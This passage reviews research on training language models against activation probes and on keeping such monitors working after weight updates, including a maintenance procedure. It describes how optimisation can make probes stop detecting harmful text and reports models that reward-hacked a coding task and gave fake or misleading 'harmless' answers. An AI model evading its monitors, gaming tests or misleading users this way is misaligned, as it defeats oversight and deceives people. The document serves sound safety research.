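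Whether a trained model is still monitorable therefore depends on the monitor. Fel and colleagues define five levels, according to how much of the original monitor developers have to replace. At the first level, the original probe works unchanged. The second requires refitting a linear probe, the third requires a nonlinear probe at the same layer, the fourth a probe at another layer, and the fifth a different model. Libon and colleagues showed that monitoring still works with a refitted linear probe, while the repeat experiment shows that much of it is lost with the original probe.

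### New activations, old text

After each change to the model, Libon and colleagues ran the same 1,500 BeaverTails replies through it and refitted the probe using the new activations and the original labels. The data are only partly on-policy, because the current model produced the activations but not the text. The refit therefore corrects for changes in how the model represents a given text, but not for changes in what the model writes.

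The second kind of change was large in these experiments. The trained models produced broken text and odd reinterpretations of requests, which probably don't resemble BeaverTails replies, so the probe had to score them without labelled examples. A fully on-policy refit would also require labelling the current model's replies, as in DAgger. Libon and colleagues had already used a language model to sort every reply into categories for their analysis, so they had most of what this labelling would require.

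Keeping the old text has the advantage that harmful examples never run out. If the researchers had used only the current model's replies, successful training would have left them with few positive examples, as happens when a controller prevents most of the harm. Mixing both sources would avoid both problems, but they didn't test a mixture. The convergence condition for repeated refitting doesn't apply here, because it assumes a fixed response to each probe, while the model's response changes with its weights.

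The tests with new probes have a similar limitation. They mostly show that the trained model's activations still distinguish harmful from benign text that the model did not write. One of the further tests used replies to the fine-tuning prompts, but the untrained model had written them. Harm may be harder or easier to detect in the trained model's own replies, and testing this would require labels for those replies.

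### Harmless answers to a different question

At the selected checkpoints, models trained with updated harmfulness probes explicitly refused in at most 1% of their responses to harmful prompts. When someone asked the trained Llama model for a tutorial on making a bomb, it explained that a "bomb" in cooking is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other replies appeared to comply but contained nothing usable. One, for example, was a program built around functions that don't exist. A large share of the replies, especially from Mistral, were broken text.

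If the developers only wanted to withhold dangerous information, the fajita recipe succeeds. It may even have an advantage over a refusal, since abliteration has nothing obvious to remove. Abliteration changed the StrongREJECT scores of the models trained with updated probes by between −0.03 and +0.07, while it raised the ordinary Llama model's score from 0.09 to 0.76.

But a reinterpretation, unlike a good refusal, doesn't tell people that the model won't help, so they can't tell whether it misunderstood. Someone with a legitimate reason for asking won't know to rephrase the question or look elsewhere. A fake program is worse, because the user may believe it works. The tone can also be badly wrong. One trained model called a request about manipulating someone into suicide a wonderful topic, then listed warning signs and ways to support the person. StrongREJECT measures how much a response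 helps someone cause harm, so it barely penalises any of this.

Such replies appear because the loss specifies a region that activations should stay in but not what a good answer looks like, so a recipe can satisfy it as well as a refusal can. Libon and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Developers who want refusals could combine the probe loss with examples of good refusals, or with a reward for saying honestly that the model won't help.

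The honesty experiments had fewer such problems. The trained Qwen model stayed coherent and usually challenged false premises. For example, when a user asked for an article proving that the T. rex never existed, it replied that the T. rex was real. Still, a user who wants persuasive fiction might prefer the untrained model's response.

The reduction in harmfulness was also fragile. Libon and colleagues trained the Llama models further on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations. The harmfulness of the model trained with the updated polytope rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the ordinary Llama model stayed at 0.12. The researchers suggest that further training overrides a small change to a model that was originally willing to comply, but didn't test this explanation.

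### A probe read at the wrong token

A low training score can also result from a simple error in setting up the probe. Zhou and Tao describe one in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write short programs, rewarding it for passing one visible test. The model could cheat by writing a program that passed that test without solving the general problem. Hidden tests detected such programs.

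The probe read layer 29 and was meant to detect cheating. On 256 recorded replies, half of them cheating, it had an AUROC of 0.775 when it read the last token of the program. During training, the software appended a fixed question about whether the model had responded truthfully, along with the answer "Yes". The probe then read the last token of this added exchange, where it had never been validated.

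This explains the near-zero readings mentioned earlier. At that position, the probe's probability of cheating stayed at about one in a billion throughout training. Training penalized this probability by subtracting it from the reward and adding it to the loss, but neither could have much effect. The reward method compares replies to the same prompt, so a penalty that is nearly the same for all of them cancels out. The loss term works through its gradient, which is tiny because a logistic probe's output is almost flat at such low probabilities. Raising the underlying score by 1 would raise the penalty by less than two billionths.

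By the end of each of the three runs, between 95% and 97% of the model's programs passed the visible test but failed at least one hidden test, about the same as the 98% in a run without a monitor. Fewer than 1% passed all the tests.

The score was at its floor before training could have affected it, so this result doesn't show a model learning to evade a probe. Zhou and Tao say it also doesn't test whether a properly scaled probe would have worked. The error resembles other monitor failures on unfamiliar data, except that here a change in the reading position caused the shift. Developers can catch it before training by running the probe on labelled replies, with exactly the same reading position and format as in training, and checking that its scores still vary and separate the two groups.

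### Scoring with an unchanged copy

Training can lower a probe's score by changing the model's text or its activations. Developers can rule out the second route by having a frozen copy of the original model read the trained model's replies and running the probe on the copy's activations. Training never changes the copy, so a given reply always gets the same score, and the trained model can lower its score only by writing something different.

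In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this method to reduce hallucinations (false claims presented as fact) in Gemma-3-12B-IT. They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). One pair of probes finds the factual claims in a reply and flags those that are probably false. The model then decides whether to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and writes a short response explaining its decision. The unchanged copy reads this response, and another probe estimates the chance that it fixes the mistake. Reinforcement learning makes responses with high estimates more likely. The reward also depends on whether the original model judges the response to be legible and on topic.

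With the full system running, the hallucination rate fell by 58%. Most of this reduction came from using the probes while the model was writing. Inserted corrections made the rest of the reply more accurate, which accounted for 35 percentage points, and the corrections themselves accounted for another 13. Only 10 points came from the trained model hallucinating less by itself, although training also improved the corrections.

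Prasad and colleagues then tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. They had the model write 32 possible corrections for each error and used the probes to choose the best one. The success rate was essentially the same whether the probes read the trained model or the unchanged copy. This suggests that 360 training steps had not made the probes less effective, though the comparison covers only one training run. The researchers warn that the result could change with more training.

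Fel and colleagues explain the difference between the two routes mathematically. If z is the score and θ the model's weights, the gradient of the average score is

average of z·∇log p(text) + average of ∇z

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to θ, and p(text) is the probability that the model writes the text. The first term makes low-scoring text more likely. The second lowers the score of text the model has already written, by changing its activations. The loss of Libon and colleagues includes the second term. With an unchanged copy, the second term is zero. Developers can also score the current model and simply leave that term out of the calculation, which programmers call detaching the score.

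The table shows results for the best checkpoint from each method in Fel and colleagues' harmfulness experiment on Mistral. The rewards are based on a difference-of-means direction. Harmfulness is the StrongREJECT score. The last two columns show the share of safe prompts that the model answered, first on prompts used in selecting the checkpoint and then on other prompts.

| | Harmfulness | Original probe's AUROC | Safe prompts answered | Other safe prompts answered |
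|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 91% |
| Loss through the probe | 0.16 | 0.64 | 98% | 91% |
| Reward from current model, detached | 0.01 | 0.84 | 80% | 72% |
| Reward from unchanged copy | 0.01 | 0.84 | 80% | 67% |

Both kinds of reward kept the original probe working and removed nearly all harmful replies, but the models also declined many more safe requests. Harmfulness results on Llama were similar, with scores of 0.19 for the probe loss and 0.01 for the unchanged copy. The original probe's AUROC was 0.52 after the first method and 0.85 after the second.

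The detached reward kept the original probe's AUROC as high as the unchanged copy did. This suggests that blocking the gradient through the activations matters more than using a separate copy, at least in short runs. Two further tests support this. When Fel and colleagues used a probe as a reward instead of a loss, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. When they added a loss on the activations of a model trained only through its output, the original probe's AUROC dropped by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74.

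The researchers found the same pattern in a number puzzle, where they told an AI agent in its prompt not to open a file containing the target. After ordinary training, the agent opened the file every time. Subtracting a probe-based score from the reward stopped this almost completely, however they calculated the score. When gradients flowed through the score, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% (guessing would give 50%). Without those gradients, it stayed between 87% and 90%. A new linear probe reached at least 97% in every case. In a related chess task that the agents hadn't trained on, they opened the forbidden file at most 0.4% of the time, compared with 30% before training.

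The rotation that Libon and colleagues measured doesn't by itself show that the old probe had stopped working. Under the reward from the unchanged copy, the difference-of-means direction for harmfulness on Mistral turned by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe kept its AUROC of 0.84.

### Longer training and faster refitting

An unchanged copy prevents training from changing the activations behind the score, but the model can still learn to write text that scores well for the wrong reasons. Fel and colleagues continued training for 400 steps on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama with a reward from the unchanged copy. The original probe still had AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86, and the harmfulness score remained at 0.01. But replies to harmful prompts had turned into long moralising passages or strings of repeated refusals, and the models answered only 40% and 58% of safe prompts. A developer who checked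 only the monitor and the harmfulness score would have missed this decline.

Longer training with gradients through the probe damaged both the text and the monitor. After 400 steps on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually scored harmful replies below safe ones, though new linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87. Even the standard 50 steps could be too many. When Fel and colleagues repeated the method with updated probes, harmfulness fell to 0.05 to 0.07 by step 50, but by then the models answered only 36% to 52% of safe prompts.

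Refitting more often may also make an unwanted feature harder for a linear probe to detect. In a small artificial network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly erased whatever a linear probe could read about such a feature. When they waited at least 20 steps between erasures, the feature returned in a form that a new linear probe could read. When they waited ten steps or fewer, a linear probe could read almost nothing, but the network still used the feature, and a nonlinear probe could read it almost perfectly.

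Erasing a feature is a stronger intervention than adding a penalty to the loss, and the network was tiny, so this may not happen in language models. In the harmfulness experiments, where the researchers refitted the probe after every step, nonlinear probes beat linear ones by only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC, and by a similar margin in a model trained without any harmfulness penalty. Still, testing a nonlinear probe takes little extra work and would reveal this kind of change if it occurred.

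### The dispute over training on monitors

Some safety researchers think developers should never train a model on the output of interpretability tools, which read its internal workings. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique". Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for thoughts that are harder to detect. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* describes both views and agrees that the practice deserves its bad reputation, but defends it under certain conditions.

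*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares the danger to natural selection. Training removes the bad behaviours that the tools detect, further training for ability produces new ones, and the cycle repeats. After many rounds, only the bad behaviours that the tools can't detect remain. None of the experiments described here tests this directly, because each involves a single short period of training against one known behaviour.

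Refitting is a weaker safeguard against this danger than the AUROCs of new probes suggest, since it requires labelled examples. People can label harmful text by reading it, but they often can't tell whether a model is lying. Libon and colleagues obtained labelled examples by instructing a model to lie. A probe fitted on those lies had an AUROC of only 0.73 on MASK, even before any training against it. If a deception probe stopped working, developers might not have the labels to build an equally good replacement.

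In *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, Nanda (2026) says he doesn't know whether using these methods on the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but he thinks they could help a great deal with safety and that it would be a mistake not to find out. He also sees little immediate risk, because the leading companies' training systems would be difficult to adapt. A reader of his post questioned the difficulty, asking why developers couldn't simply use these methods in post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour.

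Fel and colleagues add that avoiding the technique wouldn't remove the underlying pressure. Developers who use a monitor to find cheating and then adjust the reward until the monitor stops detecting it are already selecting against the monitor, only more slowly. Fel, Prasad and their colleagues work at Goodfire, an interpretability company that has drawn criticism for investing in this area. But the findings include clear failures as well as successes, and the study by Libon and colleagues comes from a different group.

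Whether such training works also depends on how strong the penalties are. Zhou and Tao cite earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which models often cheated and evaded probes when the KL penalty was weak, but became honest when both the KL penalty and the probe penalty were strong enough.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a compromise in which companies could train on interpretability tools if they ran their safety evaluations on the version from before that training, trusted the new version no more than the old one, and made the old version equally available. Evaluating the old version keeps the tools reliable for the evaluation, but it can miss problems that the training introduces, such as the broken text and moralising described above. Making the old version available would defeat the purpose of the training in a case like Libon and colleagues'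 harmfulness experiment, where the old version is the one that complies with harmful requests.

Another option is to train on one monitor and keep others for auditing. A probe at a different layer may not be independent enough for auditing. In Fel and colleagues' experiments, the training loss used layer 19, but original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 upward, because the gradient also changes the layers below the one the probe reads. Tests of the model's output don't have this weakness, and they revealed the failures of the frozen probes, the misplaced probe and the long training runs.

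## Repairing a monitor after the weights change

Any change to a model's weights can make a monitor stale, meaning less accurate than it was before the change. The repair depends on whether the model now represents the monitored property differently or has stopped representing it.

Suppose activations have two coordinates. Harmful requests average (2, 0), harmless ones average (−2, 0), and a probe reads the first coordinate. If training moves the averages to (0, 2) and (0, −2), the probe's AUROC falls to 0.5, but a probe on the second coordinate would work as well as the old one did. If training instead moves both groups to (0, 0), the old probe's AUROC also falls to 0.5, and no other linear probe can separate them.

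Developers can fit a fresh probe on the updated model to tell whether the signal has moved or weakened. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) uses this test on models that learn one task after another. It fits the best linear classifier for the first task before and after further training, and uses the difference in performance to measure how much the model has forgotten. For example, if an old probe's score falls from 0.95 to 0.80 and a fresh probe reaches 0.94, then 0.14 of the 0.15 drop, or 93%, came from the signal moving.

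A fresh probe can also score well by picking up on the words of a prompt, which stay the same when the weights change. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) compared probes for unsafe requests with a classifier that saw only the text. On XSTest, a dataset whose safe prompts include alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"), the probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the text classifier. On prompts from another source, the gap for one model was only 0.03. The fresh-probe test is therefore more informative if developers also run a text classifier on the same examples.

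### Twelve kinds of update

Duan fitted linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, froze them, and tested them after up to twelve kinds of update to each model. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. In the other seven, Duan trained the model with LoRA on general instructions, refusals or the removal of personal information. Three of these merged the LoRA weights into the model, and one (QLoRA) used an underlying model that was already quantised.

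This produced 2,520 cases, each pairing one probe with one updated model. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and a probe with an AUROC below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, by type | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
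| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

These cases are weaker evidence than the same number of independent cases would be, because they come from only 21 updated models, each read by 120 probes. Merging the LoRA weights into the base model made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the training and not from how developers serve the updated model.

The monitored property mattered as well. The next table covers all updates together.

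| Property of the prompt | Median AUROC before | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains personal information | 0.85 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful | 0.95 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes | 0.98 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Should be refused | 0.99 | 7.9% | 0% |

The refusal probes held up well even though some of the updates trained the models on refusals. The privacy probes were the most fragile. Duan suggests they read a narrow feature that training easily displaces, and some of the updates directly changed how the models handle personal information. These probes also started closest to the 0.70 cut-off.

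Duan fitted new probes in 42 cases, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. So training had mostly moved the signal in these models without destroying it.

Heavier training doesn't necessarily damage a probe more. Tsatsos took probes from four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on about 800,000 examples curated with DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. This fits Duan's results, because Duan's stable refusal probes also used XSTest. But Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found losses of 5 to 10 percentage points on XSTest after short training on refusals. Developers have to test a probe after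 the weights change, because neither the size of the rotation nor the dataset is enough to predict whether it will still work.

### Realignment without labels

Duan repaired stale probes by translating the updated model's activations back into the old model's. The method, label-free realignment, works as follows:

1. Collect unlabelled texts that are not part of the monitor's test set.
2. Run each text through the old model and the updated one, and record both activations at the probe's layer.
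3. Fit a matrix A that turns the updated activation into an estimate of the old one.
4. In use, run only the updated model and apply the original probe to the translated activation.

For a linear probe with weights w and constant b, the new score is

score = w·(A h_new) + b

This equals (Aᵀw)·h_new + b, so developers can calculate the new weights Aᵀw once, and the repaired probe takes no more computation than the original. A single matrix A works for every linear probe at the same layer. Luo and colleagues used a map based on the same principle to undo an edit.

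*Lost or Hidden?* (Filus, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar map, with an added constant vector, to study forgetting in image classifiers. The map is fitted by minimising the squared error, as in Luo and colleagues' work.

Duan tested realignment on another 216 cases. 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the probe above 0.70, which is a lenient standard, but the average results were much better than that. Three updates had lowered the privacy probes' AUROC by 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. The harmfulness probes also recovered fully. When Duan shuffled the pairs or used a random rotation instead of a fitted matrix, the probes did much worse than with no repair, so the benefit depends on matching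 each text's two activations.

### Choosing the map and the texts

Realignment can also repair probes that have failed almost completely. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, worked partly with small transformers trained on artificial stories, where it was possible to check exactly what the activations contained. Probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. A linear map plus a constant, fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of activations, restored them fully. This method also worked between models trained from different random starting points, and overall it succeeded in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance.

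But more flexible maps can transfer probes less well. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between six language models from four families. With 600 unlabelled sentences, a rotation gave an AUROC of 0.88 over four tasks, while more flexible maps gave 0.81 to 0.85. The flexible maps matched the paired activations more closely, but they transferred probes less well even with 20,000 sentences.

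Fitting a map for overall accuracy favors the directions in which its training texts vary most. If those texts contain few harmful requests, they may vary little along the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, and the map can shrink that direction with little added error. One of the flexible maps shrank the least variable directions about seven times as much as the most variable ones. A rotation can't do this because it preserves lengths. Dingeto's flexible map probably avoided the problem because the stories used to fit it resembled those used to test it.

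The choice of texts can therefore matter as much as the type of map. In a test on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a model's input, Alpman and Altun first fitted the rotation on 600 sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset, and the transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC was 0.89 when they used 600 texts that mixed prose, code, dialogue and several languages, and 0.91 when they used unlabelled texts like those in the test.

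Developers who still have their labelled examples may not need a map, since they can run those examples through the new model and fit a new probe. Alpman and Altun usually prefer refitting. On their four tasks, a transferred probe did only about as well as one fitted on 4 to 57 labelled examples from the new model. Realignment is most useful when the labelled data are private or deleted, or when many probes read the same layer.

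### Behaviour, thresholds and training against the monitor

Duan's probes detect properties of the prompt, which stay the same when the model changes. Probes for the model's own behaviour are harder to transfer because that behaviour can change too. Alpman and Altun fitted probes to predict whether a model would switch its answer to agree with the user. A logistic probe fitted on the model itself had an AUROC of 0.82, but one transferred from another model had 0.62. For difference-of-means probes, the figures were 0.78 and 0.71. On one set of shared prompts, differences in the models' behaviour accounted for 98% of the drop for difference-of-means probes. Translating an activation, like undoing an edit, can only show what the old model would have done, so monitors for deception or cheating need new labels.

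Duan's criteria for staleness and repair also use AUROC, which can barely change even when a probe's threshold no longer works. Tsatsos found that, on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the original probes raised false alarms 29% to 42% of the time on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models, but the AUROC for separating these prompts from toxic ones changed by at most 0.042.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) proposes a check that needs no new labels. The check estimates the change in the false-alarm rate from the mean and spread of the updated model's scores on the harmless prompts used for calibration.

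None of Duan's updates used the monitor's score as a training signal. Training against a probe can push activations across that probe's boundary, as in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. Newly trained probes still worked on those models, so realignment might too. But if training mainly moves the activations for harmful text, a map fitted on ordinary text may not capture that movement. The texts used to fit the map would have to include harmful examples, though they wouldn't need labels.

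### When the signal is gone

No map can recover information that the activations no longer contain. Dingeto produced this failure, called representation collapse, while studying tools that explain activations in words. In these tools, one network writes an explanation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from it. Dingeto trained the model being explained so that its activations moved closer to their own reconstructions. At every training strength tested, information that a probe could previously read disappeared, and newly trained probes failed too.

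As a simplified example, suppose an activation is (a, b), but the explanation covers only a, so the reconstruction is (a, 0). Training the model to make the activation match its reconstruction pushes b towards zero and erases whatever b represented. In Dingeto's experiments, the model's perplexity didn't change, so a routine check of how well it predicts text would have missed the erasure. Developers who train a model to make its activations easier to explain should therefore check that newly trained probes can still read properties the explanations leave out.

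Ordinary training can also make information harder to read from a model's activations. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M with small linear classifiers attached, to make it easy to read from the activations which of 64 words had recently appeared. Fresh probes then had an average AUROC of about 0.99. After Dingeto removed the classifiers and continued normal language training, the average AUROC fell to 0.84 within 250 steps and 0.80 by step 2,000, close to the 0.78 of a comparison model that never had the classifiers. Applying the classifier loss at every tenth step kept it at about 0.87. These results come from one run each on a small model, but they suggest that developers who train a model to make a property readable may need to continue that training.

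Repeated updates may gradually make realignment less effective. Filus and colleagues trained image classifiers on ten tasks in sequence and tracked features that represented recurring visual patterns. After further training, many of these features appeared to vanish, but a linear map recovered a large share of them. Recovery weakened somewhat as the number of later tasks grew, and a simple nonlinear map did not significantly improve it.

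### Describing activations by reference examples

Relative representations aim to make a probe less sensitive to updates from the start. Instead of reading an activation directly, the probe reads how similar it is to the activations of a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors. Bakker and Louizos measure similarity as an angle. For an input x and anchors a₁ to a_k, the i-th number the probe reads is

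d_i = arccos[ h(x)·h(a_i) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(a_i)‖) ]

If an update rotated every activation in the same way, including those of the anchors, all of these angles would stay the same.

Bakker and Louizos tested a local version, which computes the angles at one layer, and a global version, which first joins the activations from several layers into one long vector. They fitted probes on XSTest and then used LoRA or QLoRA to train the models to refuse harmful requests. The table gives the range of average changes in AUROC, in percentage points, over four training setups per model.

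| Model | Ordinary probe | Local anchors | Global anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −9.8 to −8.0 | −7.4 to −4.0 | −4.2 to −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −8.1 to −4.8 | −13.0 to −6.5 | −1.2 to −0.1 |

Global anchors reduced the loss by more than half on the smaller model and nearly eliminated it on the larger one. Local anchors increased it on the larger model, which suggests that much of the benefit of global anchors comes from combining layers. The test didn't include an ordinary probe that reads the same six layers together, so it can't separate the effect of combining layers from the effect of anchoring.

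Rotation preserves angles, but that doesn't explain the benefit either, because the explanation requires running the anchors through the updated model and the results in the table use their original activations. When Bakker and Louizos recomputed the anchors' activations with the updated model, the global version did about equally well in some setups and worse in others. With 512 training examples on the 3B model, for instance, the losses rose from 3.3 to 5.8 points and from 3.6 to 6.5 points.

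Alpman and Altun found that a rotation worked better than global anchors for moving probes between different models, by 0.11 AUROC with logistic probes and 0.19 with difference-of-means probes. They did not compare the two methods on updates to a single model.

### A maintenance procedure

The following procedure combines these results.

1. **Before the update, save what a repair would need.** Keep the old weights, the labelled examples, and several thousand unlabelled texts that resemble the traffic the monitor reads. If storing the old model is impractical, keep its activations on those texts.
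2. **Recheck after any training of the weights, however small.** After quantisation, spot checks are probably enough. If there are too many monitors to test at once, start with the most fragile. Duan trained a predictor that ranks monitors by their risk of failure before anyone tests them on the updated model. With enough time to recheck 30% of cases, it found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than a simple table of past averages.
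3. **Measure the ranking and the threshold separately.** Run the old probe on labelled examples and record its AUROC, along with the detection and false-alarm rates at the current threshold. If only the threshold has failed, reset it on harmless examples from the monitor's own traffic. When Alpman and Altun set a threshold for 5% false alarms on unrelated prompts, it caused 31% on XSTest.
4. **If the AUROC has dropped, fit a fresh probe.** If it works, deploy it or realign the old one. If it fails, try a nonlinear probe and other layers before concluding that the signal is gone.
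5. **If nothing can read the signal, stop relying on that monitor.** Developers can reject the update, monitor the text instead, or have a frozen copy of the old model read the new model's replies. The copy can assess what the new model writes, but it can't recover information that exists only in the new model's activations.
6. **Test the repaired monitor on text the new model wrote.** For a property of the model's behaviour, label the new replies and include them when refitting.
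7. **For a controller, test the edits as well.** Even if the probe works again, the old steering vector may no longer have the same effect. In early experiments, Alpman and Altun also tried using rotated activations and weights to change a model's computation, but the results failed the criteria they had set in advance. After repairing the probe, reset the threshold on new rollouts with the controller switched on.
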